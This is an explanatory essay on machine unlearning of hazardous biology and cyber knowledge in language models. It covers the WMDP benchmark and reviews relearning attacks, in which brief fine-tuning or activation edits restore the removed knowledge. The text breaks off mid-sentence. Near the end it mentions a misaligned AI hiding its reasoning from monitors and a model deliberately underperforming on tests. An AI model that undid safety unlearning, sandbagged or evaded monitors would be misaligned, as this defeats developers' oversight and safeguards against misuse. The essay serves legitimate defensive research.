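# Relearning attacks on machine unlearning and what they imply for research priorities

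## What unlearning is and what it is meant to do

Machine unlearning means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some chosen piece of knowledge. The idea began with privacy. *Unlearning in LLMs* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026) traces it to data-protection rules and the need to remove particular people's records from systems already in use. A company can erase a record from its database, but a model that learned from the record may still reproduce it. More recently, researchers have applied unlearning to language models that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In these cases, the developer wants to remove a whole body of knowledge and is worried about people who want to recover it.

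### Weights, pretraining and fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a single number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training adjusts these weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Nobody enters facts into the network by hand. When the model processes text, the text passes through the layers as long lists of numbers called activations. Activations differ with every input, even though the weights stay the same. Much of the dispute over unlearning is about which of the two a method has really changed.

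In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) uses the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948 as an example. Every document that mentions the date makes the model more likely to continue "The World Health Organization was founded in" with "1948". The fact is stored as small changes to a great many weights, which also serve other purposes, so an engineer can't simply look it up and delete it.

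Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a much smaller set of texts. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, keep to a tone or decline certain requests. It costs far less than building a leading system from scratch, which now costs hundreds of millions of dollars according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Most unlearning is fine-tuning meant to remove knowledge or capabilities from a model, and the relearning attack that undoes it is also fine-tuning.

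### Why refusal may not be enough

Developers usually guard against dangerous requests by training the model to refuse them. But a model that refuses to explain something can still have the explanation in its weights, and people have become good at getting past refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to avoid triggering them. The Second Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported that sophisticated attackers succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts, even after a year of improvements in defences. Deeb and Roger note that fine-tuning on a few examples can also wear away refusal.

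A model that didn't know the subject would be safer in both cases, because a successful jailbreak would have no dangerous knowledge to release. The surest way to get such a model is to delete the dangerous documents and repeat all of pretraining, but that is a lot of work for a developer who already has a finished model. Unlearning is meant to achieve roughly the same result with a short fine-tuning run.

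Much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses. Vaccine researchers need virology, and people who defend networks need to know how intruders work. Unlearning makes a model less useful to them, and refusal does so to a lesser degree or not at all. An unlearning method therefore has to remove dangerous knowledge while keeping the model useful for legitimate work, and these goals conflict.

### The objective

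Most methods start from two collections of text. The forget set is the data whose influence the developer wants to lose, and the retain set is the data on which the model should go on performing well. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give a general form that covers most of the field. Leaving out one optional term, it is

$$J(\theta) = \lambda_f L_f(\theta) + \lambda_r L_r(\theta).$$

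Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights of the model that the developer is changing. The forget loss, $L_f$, falls as the model gets worse on the forget set, and the retain loss, $L_r$, rises as the model gets worse on the retain set. The multipliers $\lambda_f$ and $\lambda_r$ are zero or positive and set how much each loss counts. An algorithm adjusts $\theta$ step by step to minimize the total, $J$. The optional term penalizes moving the weights too far from their starting values.

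The retain term is needed because forgetting alone is trivial. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is useless, even though it has perfectly forgotten the forget set.

In the privacy setting, unlearning succeeds completely if the unlearned model is indistinguishable from one trained from the start without the forget set. Xu and colleagues add that, strictly, the two procedures must give the same probability distribution over weights, so matching answers on a list of prompts is not enough. The standard is less clear for hazardous knowledge. A model may have learned virology from textbooks, papers, news stories and forum posts that nobody has catalogued, so any forget set a developer assembles is only a sample of the subject, and the method has to generalise from that sample to the rest.

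### Gradient ascent

The oldest approach for language models runs training backwards. Write $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that the model gives to the continuation $y$ after the text $x$. Ordinary training minimises $-\log \pi_\theta(y|x)$, which is small when the model finds the right continuation likely. Gradient ascent flips the sign and uses as its forget loss

$$L_f(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right],$$

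where $D_f$ is the forget set and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over it. Minimising this makes "1948" less and less likely after the sentence about the World Health Organization.

The logarithm of a probability has no lower limit, so the loss can keep falling after the model has forgotten the fact. With natural logarithms, a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of about −4.6, and one in ten thousand gives −9.2. Zhang and colleagues found that the updates keep roughly their full size even for examples the model has already forgotten, so the weights keep drifting away from sensible values. They call the result catastrophic collapse. General ability drops quickly towards zero, the model begins to produce gibberish, and the quality of the forgetting improves briefly and then gets worse. A developer can stop early, but the right moment varied from case to case, and Zhang and colleagues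 could find no pattern. Adding a retain loss, a combination called gradient difference, helps somewhat.

### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues proposed negative preference optimization, or NPO, as a repair. It borrows from a common fine-tuning technique in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats every item in the forget set as a rejected answer and does without the preferred ones:

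$$L_f(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_f}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns, and $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. The 1 inside the logarithm keeps the loss from falling below zero.

Its practical effect is to multiply each gradient-ascent update by a weight,

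$$W = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^{\beta}}{\pi_\theta^{\beta} + \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

At the start the two models are identical, so $W$ equals 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. If $\beta$ is 1 and the model now assigns "1948" a hundredth of its original probability, $W$ is about 0.02, and NPO has almost stopped pushing that probability down. In a simplified mathematical setting, Zhang and colleagues proved that the model's weights drift in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only logarithmically under NPO. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes the same as gradient ascent.

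Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark built from the biographies of 200 invented authors. They fine-tuned a model on all the biographies, then had it unlearn some of them. When the task was to forget a tenth of the authors, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that came close to a retrained model's answers while keeping most general ability. Oddly, increasing the weight on the retain term at first improved forgetting too. They conjecture that the retain term preserves the form of a normal answer while the forget term removes the specific facts, so the model gives fluent but wrong replies, much as a model that had never seen the biographies would. These tests compare only the models' outputs, so they don't establish what the weights contain.

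### Representation misdirection

Gradient ascent and NPO both work on the model's outputs, while Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) works on the activations in the middle of the network. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) introduced RMU, which became the usual baseline for comparing unlearning methods.

The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and picks one layer. Next comes a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ in the space of that layer's activations, drawn once and then held fixed. The forget loss is

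$$L_{\mathrm{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_f}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t\in x}\left\lVert M_{\mathrm{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u}\right\rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $x$ is a text with $n$ tokens, $t$ is one of those tokens, $M_{\mathrm{updated}}(t)$ is the list of activations that the changing model produces for it, and $c$ is a number that sets how large the target is. The double bars measure squared distance. Minimising this loss drags the activations on hazardous text towards one oversized, meaningless point. The retain loss has the same form, except that it uses harmless text and replaces the target $c\,\mathbf{u}$ with $M_{\mathrm{frozen}}(t)$, the activations of the original model. The full loss is $L_{\mathrm{forget}} + \alpha L_{\mathrm{retain}}$, with $\alpha$ as the weight on retention. Li and colleagues found that they needed to update only three layers.

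When the unlearned model meets a question about a dangerous pathogen, for example, its middle layers fill with noise that the later layers cannot use. The online analysis *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* describes this as flooding the model with "junk". In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran a close relative of RMU on a small model called Zephyr-7B and replaced the random direction with one associated with truthfulness. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 54.4% to 28.2%, compared with 25.6% for a random direction, and the model also did better on a test of truthfulness. The direction in which the activations are pushed seems to matter rather little, as long as they are moved away from where they were. Moving them may not erase any knowledge, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that RMU perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

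### The WMDP benchmark

Researchers need a test of dangerous knowledge to tell whether unlearning works on it, but a good public test might itself be dangerous. The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP) is an attempt to avoid this problem. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, built it with the company Scale AI and a consortium of academics and technical consultants, and released it in March 2024. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Each has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

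The benchmark measures hazardous knowledge by proxy. According to *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the release, the questions cover information that is correlated with hazardous knowledge, adjacent to it or a component of it, rather than instructions for a weapon. The assumption is that a model that has lost this related knowledge will also have lost the dangerous knowledge itself. Domain experts flagged anything they judged sensitive, two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls.

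Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish and privately tested Zephyr-7B on them before and after unlearning. Both times, its accuracy was close to its accuracy on the public questions. This is decent evidence that the public questions are a good proxy for more hazardous ones of the same kind. It does not show that someone who can answer such questions, or who has a model that can, is much closer to having a weapon, and multiple-choice scores have weaknesses of their own.

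Li and colleagues used biology papers and cybersecurity passages as forget sets and general Wikipedia text as the retain set. They did not use the benchmark's questions for unlearning. They also did not unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the damage to general ability. The results below are in percent and include scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, to measure how much general ability the models kept.

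| Model | WMDP biology, before and after RMU | WMDP cybersecurity, before and after | MMLU, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

These results were striking in 2024. Hazardous scores fell most of the way to chance while general scores barely moved, and none of the three older methods that Li and colleagues tried on Zephyr-7B came close to that trade-off. But the averages hide some collateral damage, because RMU removed a good part of the introductory knowledge in these fields along with the dangerous material. Zephyr-7B's score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, roughly chance, on MMLU's virology questions and from 65.0% to 45.0% on computer security.

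The models in the table are now outdated, and their scores are mainly of historical interest, but WMDP and RMU are still in use. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (November 2026) tests a new technique on WMDP, with RMU as the baseline to beat and Zephyr-7B as one of its two models.

### Suppression and removal

A score near 25% shows that a model no longer gives the right answers, which can happen in two quite different ways.

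In the World Health Organization example, suppose that after unlearning, the model answers that it doesn't know the founding year. Unlearning has only suppressed the year if the weights still carry the tilt towards 1948 and something downstream blocks or garbles it. Removal means that the tilt is gone, so the model has to be taught the year again before it can give it. A user could not tell suppression from removal in conversation.

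Deeb and Roger count a fact as removed if the weights after unlearning reveal nothing about the true answer. If the organisation had instead been founded in 1949, and the training documents had said so, the final weights should look no different, apart from the ordinary randomness of training. In symbols, $I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$, where $Y$ is the true answer, $\theta$ the weights after the original training, $U$ the unlearning procedure, and $I$ mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The definition suits only facts that nobody could guess from general knowledge, and a founding date is partly guessable, since somebody who had never heard it could still rule out the Middle Ages.

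Early tests suggested that unlearning removes knowledge, but they were limited. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict the right answer from a model's activations, and the probes did only slightly better than chance on models treated with RMU. But RMU fills those activations with noise, so the probes would be expected to fail whether or not the weights still held the knowledge. Deeb and Roger point out more generally that probes are too weak to detect everything the weights contain. Li and colleagues also ran an automated search for jailbreaks on Yi-34B. It broke the original model in fewer than 50 steps and got only gibberish from the unlearned one after 2,500, but the search used only one question from each field.

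A relearning attack is a more demanding test because it changes the model's weights. The attacker briefly fine-tunes an unlearned model so that the targeted knowledge returns. This requires access to either the weights or a fine-tuning service offered by the developer. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, whereas a closed-weight model stays on the developer's servers, and the developer decides whether customers can fine-tune it. In an appendix, Li and colleagues report running a relearning attack that RMU did not withstand. They considered this outside their threat model, arguing that a closed-weight developer can always apply unlearning just before serving the model.

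### Four agendas

Unlearning is one of four lines of work that compete for much the same money and many of the same researchers.

- **Unlearning** acts on a model that already exists. It is cheap to apply, and its value depends heavily on whether it removes knowledge or merely suppresses it.
- **Pretraining data filtering** takes hazardous documents out of the training data so that the model never learns them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this by training models from scratch on filtered text.
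- **Tamper resistance** is the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to a model's weights or internal activations. Research under this heading tries to build safeguards that an attacker cannot cheaply fine-tune away.
- **Access restriction** controls who can use, fine-tune or download a model, and for what. Li and colleagues themselves suggest pairing it with unlearning, so that the public gets the unlearned model and vetted researchers get the full one.

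The four can work together, and a careful developer might want all of them. But researchers have limited time and funders have limited money, so more work on better forget losses can mean less work on better filters. Given that a short bout of fine-tuning so often restores unlearned knowledge, should the next grant and the next research team go to unlearning or to one of the other three?

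## The case for spending less on unlearning

The argument for moving money away from unlearning has five steps.

1. Funders pay for the unlearning of hazardous knowledge mainly to stop determined misuse.
2. People determined to misuse a model can often fine-tune it.
3. Brief fine-tuning undoes current unlearning methods.
4. Successive methods have failed in this same way, so the next one probably will too.
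5. So the next grant or research team would do more good in data filtering, tamper resistance or access restriction.

Who can fine-tune a model and what happens when they do are empirical questions. The track record of past methods is also empirical, but expecting it to continue is a judgment. Treating misuse by determined attackers as the right test of unlearning is partly a judgment too. The conclusion is entirely a judgment, since it compares the returns on four agendas and none of the experiments below measures those returns.

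The claim about unlearning's purpose has decent support. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) justifies unlearning by citing malicious users who want help with explosives, biological and chemical weapons, or cyberattacks. It adds that an unlearned model should ideally remain unable to help them even after small amounts of fine-tuning. Critics who test unlearning by fine-tuning are therefore applying a standard that a major official assessment had already set. Li and colleagues set a lower standard for RMU by leaving relearning outside their threat model, and a developer worried mostly about casual users might reasonably do the same.

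*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (Hu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who has either the model's weights or access to a fine-tuning service, and who needs neither the original model nor the full forget set. The assumption of access is much more likely to hold for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the operator of a fine-tuning service can refuse or screen customers.

### Recovery from loosely related text

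In the simplest relearning test, the attacker fine-tunes the model on text that contains the answers, so the model may just be learning them afresh, as any model would. Hu and colleagues, in a paper first circulated as *Jogging the Memory*, avoided this problem by using text that did not contain the answers, and they call the result benign relearning.

In one test, Hu and colleagues used a small model, Phi-1.5, and TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. After gradient ascent, the model could no longer complete a list of one author's books and gave "Tensor Law" instead. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers that mentioned only a different book by the same author. The model now gave the right title, "Le Petit Sultan", which was not in the new text. Nobody could guess that title from general knowledge, so the model must still have stored it.

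They ran a similar test on Llama-2-7B with the Harry Potter novels. When asked which character campaigns for the rights of house-elves, the unlearned model output "Emily". After fine-tuning on excerpts with every sentence naming Hermione Granger removed, it output "Hermione Granger". In both tests, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time after light unlearning, and less often after longer unlearning. In the TOFU test, the success rate also began to fall after about 40 steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one adjustment of the weights.

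Hu and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then fine-tuned the model on a small amount of general background from public articles, making sure that the text answered none of the test questions directly. GPT-4 graded the model's free-form answers to 70 WMDP questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Gradient ascent lowered this to 1.67, and relearning raised it to 5.2. With gradient difference, the score fell to 1.09 and rose to 5.2 after relearning, and with NPO it fell to 1 and rose to 5.08. These figures come from a low-compute form of unlearning that trains only a small set of added weights, which Hu and colleagues found especially easy to undo. Relearning also worked against unlearning that changed all the weights.

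Results for RMU were more mixed. Hu and colleagues easily restored the multiple-choice scores of a model unlearned with RMU, but could not get it to complete sentences about the unlearned material. This qualifies the argument, because an attacker needs explanations and would get little help from a model that can only pick the right answer from four options.

### Unlearning compared with refusal training

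Unlearning is supposed to be better than teaching a model to refuse, because a refusing model still has the knowledge. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They compared three versions of Zephyr-7B: one treated with RMU, one treated with NPO, and one they trained to refuse questions on the same hazardous topics. For the refusal training they used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preferred and rejected answers and is the method NPO derives from. The unprotected model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology and 58.1% on MMLU.

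| Protection | WMDP biology, protected | After fine-tuning on 10 texts | After altering activations only | MMLU, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 61.6 | 64.7 | 57.1 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 52.7 | 45.1 | 52.1 |
| Refusal training (DPO) | 27.9 | 57.0 | 50.7 | 49.7 |

The ten texts came from the retain set, which by design leaves out the hazardous material. Fine-tuning on them hardly affected general ability. Fine-tuning on 1,000 such texts completely restored the knowledge under all three protections.

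The activation results are at least as big a problem for unlearning. Łucki and colleagues left the weights unchanged and, while the model was running, cancelled out the change that unlearning had made to its activations. The RMU model then scored slightly higher than the original. The method involved no training, so it could not have taught the model anything. It did require the original model for comparison, and an attacker who had the original would have no reason to attack the unlearned one. The result is therefore more useful for diagnosing unlearning than for predicting what attackers will do, although Łucki and colleagues also developed a version that doesn't need the original.

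Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning's practical advantage over safety training is doubtful. RMU's results in the table are worse than that suggests, since plain refusal held up better against the ten texts. But RMU did far less damage to general ability, so a developer could still prefer it. NPO resisted best, and Łucki and colleagues saw signs of deeper unlearning in it, but it lost six points on MMLU.

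### Tampering as a way to evaluate models

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the same tests on eight unlearning methods, so their findings are less likely to reflect bad luck than failures in two or three methods would be. They used each method to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn hazardous biology, saved the model at several stages, and attacked the saved versions in eleven ways. Five attacks used only prompts, and the other six tampered with the model's weights or activations.

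The original model scored 70% on WMDP biology. Representation rerouting, the unlearning method that best balanced forgetting with general ability, lowered the score to 26%. The strongest prompt attack raised it only to 28%, while the strongest tampering attack raised it to 66%. For two other methods, tampering raised the score from 26% to 57% (RMU) and from 24% to 71% (ELM), the latter a full recovery of the original score. Fine-tuning was the most effective kind of tampering, and Che and colleagues report that it could undo leading methods within 16 steps.

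Only TAR, a method designed specifically to resist tampering, seemed to withstand the attacks. Under the strongest one, the treated model's score rose only from 28% to 36%. But nobody would want to use that model, because it could barely write. It scored about 1.2 on a ten-point test of written answers, compared with 7.8 for the original model.

Che and colleagues mainly wanted to improve how developers evaluate models. Searching for harmful prompts gives only a lower bound on how dangerous a model is, because a worse prompt may remain undiscovered. Testing a model by tampering with it adds a margin of safety, much as engineers design buildings for loads well beyond those they expect. Across the unlearned models, the success of fine-tuning attacks correlated with the success of prompt attacks and usually exceeded it. A relearning test therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an undiscovered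 jailbreak might extract, which is useful even to a developer who will never release the weights. Developers who do release weights clearly need such tests, yet Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety tests of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

### The record in 2026

Later methods might have fixed the problem, which would make these findings out of date. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, September 2026) compared twelve methods on four models and ran a relearning attack on nearly all the resulting models. Each attack used 50 documents from the forget set. This design is less careful than Hu and colleagues', because some of the documents might contain answers to the test questions, but 50 documents could hardly teach a model several hundred answers. The table gives accuracy in percent for Llama-3.1-8B. General accuracy covers every MMLU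 subject except virology, college biology and computer security, which are close to the unlearned topics.

| Method | WMDP biology, unlearned | After relearning | General accuracy, unlearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 69.8 | – | 65.7 |
| RMU | 32.9 | 69.4 | 64.7 |
| Adaptive-RMU | 26.9 | 68.7 | 61.4 |
| NPO | 52.9 | 69.4 | 62.9 |
| SimNPO | 50.2 | 69.7 | 60.8 |
| DPO | 64.1 | 69.8 | 64.1 |
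| Gradient ascent | 24.7 | 24.7 | 26.8 |
| Gradient difference | 24.7 | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| LoKU+FILA | 23.4 | 24.8 | 25.3 |

Gradient ascent looks like the most robust method in the biology columns, where relearning had no effect on it, but this is because the model has collapsed. Its general accuracy is close to guessing, and relearning on fifty documents can't repair the model. Ataee and Triantafillou warn against mistaking this collapse for resistance to attack.

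They also offer a way to spot it that doesn't depend on exam scores. For each weight $\theta_i$ and each collection of texts $C$, they compute

$$\hat F_i(C) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}(x;\theta)$ is the model's prediction loss on text $x$. The value is large when a small change in that weight would make a big difference to the model's predictions on such texts. Comparing these values before and after unlearning shows where the method has disturbed the model. On ordinary Wikipedia text, the three collapsed models had shifted by 11% to 15%, and the five models that recovered their knowledge by about 2% or less. On hazardous text, the models with larger shifts tended to recover more. A big internal change was evidently no guarantee of removal.

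Three of the remaining four methods barely lowered the score on hazardous knowledge, and the last one wrecked the model. So on Llama-3.1-8B, none of the twelve methods produced a working model that lost that knowledge and did not relearn it.

Unlearning worked even less well on the largest model in the study, Qwen3-32B. The model scored 81.5% on WMDP biology before unlearning and at least that much after ten of the twelve methods, which left nothing for a relearning attack to recover in those cases. However, Ataee and Triantafillou list only one group of settings per method, so part of this failure may come from settings that did not suit a larger model.

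In a paper from January 2026, revised in November, Dang and colleagues replaced RMU's random direction with meaningful ones and also attacked their own models. Their version with a random direction had cut Zephyr-7B's biology score from 63.9% to 26.8%, but fine-tuning on five texts from the forget set brought it back to 59.0%. The versions that used directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment looked much more resistant, scoring 25.3% and 29.1% after the same attack.

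The apparent success of these two methods did not hold up in further tests. When Dang and colleagues cancelled the change in activations, as Łucki and colleagues had done, the scores rose to 62.8% and 63.8%. Fine-tuning on somewhat more text also restored the knowledge. Dang and colleagues accept that their methods probably do not erase anything. Surviving one small attack is weak evidence of robustness, because another attack of about the same size may succeed.

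### Which text brings the knowledge back

The premise that the next method will fail too would be stronger if researchers agreed on why earlier methods failed. They still disagree, for example, about what kind of text causes relearning.

Hu and colleagues think the text used for relearning has to be related to the lost knowledge. They reason that the forget loss makes each token in the forget set less likely but does not break the associations between tokens. If "Mark" often followed "Anthony" in training, making "Anthony" likely again may also bring back "Mark". They tested this on a model that had memorised lists of names, using text that contained the first name but never the second. The attack eventually recovered the pair in every trial when it had occurred seven times in each list, but never when it had occurred only once. For BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, Hu and several of the same colleagues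 sorted texts into three levels of topical relevance and found that more relevant texts restored more of the lost knowledge.

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, reran the BLUR comparison and found two problems with it. The sets of text differed in size, so the models trained on larger sets received more updates. Recovery also rises and falls during training, so measuring it at one fixed point can favour one set by chance. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and recorded the highest recovery during training, most of the advantage of topical text disappeared. In the Harry Potter test, even "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text, worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

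They argue that sentence form is what matters. To measure it, they count the fewest single-character edits that turn one sentence into another, $d_{\mathrm{Lev}}$, and compute

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1,s_2) = 1 - \frac{d_{\mathrm{Lev}}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $|s|$ is the length of a sentence in characters. Identical sentences score 1. Yoon and colleagues had Llama-2-7B unlearn ten TOFU authors and then tried to recover the authors' full names. One set of fine-tuning text asked other things about the same ten people, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names, in the same wording as the test, but of different people. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.23 for the first set and 0.45 for the second.

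Text with the same form restored more under all three unlearning methods tested. At one stage of gradient ascent, text about the same people restored nothing however long training continued, while text about strangers worked within a few updates. This is surprising because the questions about birthplaces contain the very names the model was supposed to recover.

The two sides may be closer than they sound. One comparison in Hu and colleagues' experiment with names fits Yoon and colleagues' view fairly well. English text ending in "Anthony" recovered the pair every time. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" did so 9% of the time, exactly as often as gibberish, and English women's names did so 20% of the time. In this small example, at least, the attack needed both the name and an English setting to work well.

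For hazardous knowledge, the question is harder to settle because topic and form usually go together. Łucki and colleagues undid RMU with ten texts from the retain set, which were "unrelated" only in that they left out the dangerous parts. The texts were still biology papers, like much of what the model had unlearned. Dang and colleagues found that such papers restored the knowledge and that Wikipedia articles did not, which both theories would predict.

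Another of their results fits neither theory. Fine-tuning on five cybersecurity texts raised the biology score of the random-direction model from 26.8% to 58.1%, even though cybersecurity pages differ from virology papers in both subject and style. Dang and colleagues had unlearned the two fields together, so perhaps one mechanism was suppressing both, and disabling it for one field disabled it for the other. That would also explain why so little text is enough, since the attacker would only have to disable that mechanism rather than restore thousands of facts one by one.

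The dispute matters for funding because the theories suggest different fixes. If form is the main cause, a developer can paraphrase the forget set into many sentence patterns before unlearning. Yoon and colleagues tried this and report that it suppresses benign relearning and does less harm to general ability. This could be valuable to a company that fine-tunes an unlearned model on its customer-service logs and wants to avoid accidentally restoring what was removed. It is less reassuring about determined misuse, because an attacker can choose whatever fine-tuning text works.

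### Forgetting documents and losing an ability

Another objection is conceptual and would stand even if relearning attacks stopped working. Ataee and Triantafillou cite *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, by Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, among works that question whether apparent forgetting is removal, since people may be able to reverse or bypass it. They also draw on a distinction between untraining, which removes the influence of particular documents, and unlearning in a stricter sense, which removes a concept or behaviour.

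Privacy law mostly calls for untraining, but someone worried about weapons wants the stricter kind. If a method removed every trace of a thousand virology papers, the model would still know general biology and be able to reason, and a capable enough model might work out some of what the papers contained. A user could also paste one of the papers into the prompt. The method would meet its definition without making the user much less dangerous.

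This is a good reason not to treat unlearning as a complete answer to misuse. It is a weaker reason for moving money away from unlearning than it first appears, because it also applies to pretraining data filtering. A model that never saw the thousand papers still has the same general knowledge of biology, and a user can still supply the missing information in the prompt.

### From failed methods to a smaller agenda

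Even if all the experiments are right and current methods do fail against anyone who can fine-tune the model, it doesn't follow that funders should spend less on unlearning research. A funder deciding on the next grant wants to know what that grant would achieve, and the failures of existing methods are only indirect evidence of that, because the research wouldn't need funding if those methods already worked.

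Suppose a funder with five million dollars estimates that spending it on unlearning has a 5% chance of producing a method that survives serious attacks, and that spending it on filtering has a 3% chance of producing an equally valuable advance. The funder should choose unlearning, even though it will very probably fail. The relearning experiments are a reason to lower the 5% estimate, perhaps by a lot, but they provide almost no information about the 3%, and the argument for moving the money depends on both estimates.

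How far to lower the first number depends on how much the failures have in common. Che and colleagues tested eight methods and Ataee and Triantafillou tested twelve, but the attempts are not independent. Both studies include RMU and gradient difference, some of the other methods are variants of RMU or NPO, and most work by briefly fine-tuning a finished model with some combination of forget loss and retain loss. Nearly all the tests used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

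This overlap makes the record a poorer guide to really different methods, some of which may be sturdier. It also worsens the outlook for close relatives of RMU and NPO, because methods that work on outputs and methods that work on activations have both failed, and it's hard to see why another variation on either would succeed. Early signs that a method removes knowledge deeply can be misleading. In 2024, NPO resisted relearning from ten texts better than its rivals did, but in 2026, fifty forget-set documents restored the knowledge almost completely.

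So far, there is even less evidence on the alternatives. Among these experiments, TAR comes closest to a test of tamper resistance, and it withstood the attacks only because the model had largely stopped working. The experiments don't test filtering or access restriction. These may well be better investments, but showing that requires evidence about their own results and costs, ideally under the same attacks.

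The argument does support a narrower cut. A new forget loss whose only evidence is a low WMDP score and a good MMLU score deserves very little money, because RMU had both in 2024 and ten texts were enough to undo its unlearning. A funder could reasonably refuse such proposals now and ask that any new method be tested against several kinds of tampering, with the model's general ability reported alongside the results. That would leave money for researchers trying different approaches and for those designing the attacks.

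## The case for continuing to fund unlearning

Someone can accept every experiment that undid RMU and NPO and still want to fund unlearning. Most work on unlearning hazardous knowledge is less than three years old. Supporters see relearning attacks as a normal part of improving a young technique, because attackers find where a method breaks and researchers then build one that doesn't break there.

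The same argument could be used to defend almost any failing programme against cuts, so supporters also need a reason to want unlearning in particular and some evidence that newer methods fail less badly than older ones.

### Hazards that turn up after training

Suppose a company finishes pretraining a model in March, and in June biologists realise that a line of published research is more dangerous than anyone had thought. No filter would have caught those papers, because nobody considered them hazardous in March. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, point out that retraining a very large model after such a discovery is often prohibitively expensive. The company could instead use unlearning to correct its existing model at far lower cost. This works only on copies the company still controls, so the option is worth more for closed models.

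Developers won't discover every hazard at once, though, so they may need to run unlearning repeatedly. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) notes that each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have already damaged. The damage accumulates, and after enough rounds the model can become unstable and lose much of its useful knowledge. A single hazard may also take several attempts, because developers keep discovering new ways it can appear. Nobody yet knows whether they should save up requests and handle them together. The ability to correct a finished model is clearly useful when it needs one or two corrections, but less clearly so when it needs a steady stream of them.

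### Fabien Roger's argument for removing information

Fabien Roger has made the most ambitious case for unlearning research. He and Aghyad Deeb ran some of the harshest tests of unlearning and found that no method removed much of what a model had learned in pretraining. Roger still thinks removal is possible and would be valuable.

Removing dangerous knowledge from a model would help prevent misuse, since no jailbreak can extract facts the model no longer has. It could also stop a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, from causing harm it would need that knowledge to carry out. Some information is so hard to rediscover that removing it would help even if nobody could see the AI's reasoning. The AI could work out other information with enough thought, but with current designs it would probably have to write down much of its reasoning, where a monitor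 could notice it. The chance of catching it this way shrinks as models get better at solving problems without writing their reasoning down.

Roger also argues that developers could check whether removal had worked. They would take a set of facts that are unrelated to each other and should all be gone, fine-tune the model on some of them, and test it on the rest. If the information has left the weights, training on the first group cannot improve the model's answers on the second. The fine-tuning also pushes the model to answer as well as it can, so a model that was deliberately underperforming would have trouble continuing to do so. Other ways of limiting what an AI can use are harder to verify.

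Roger suggests three routes to removal:

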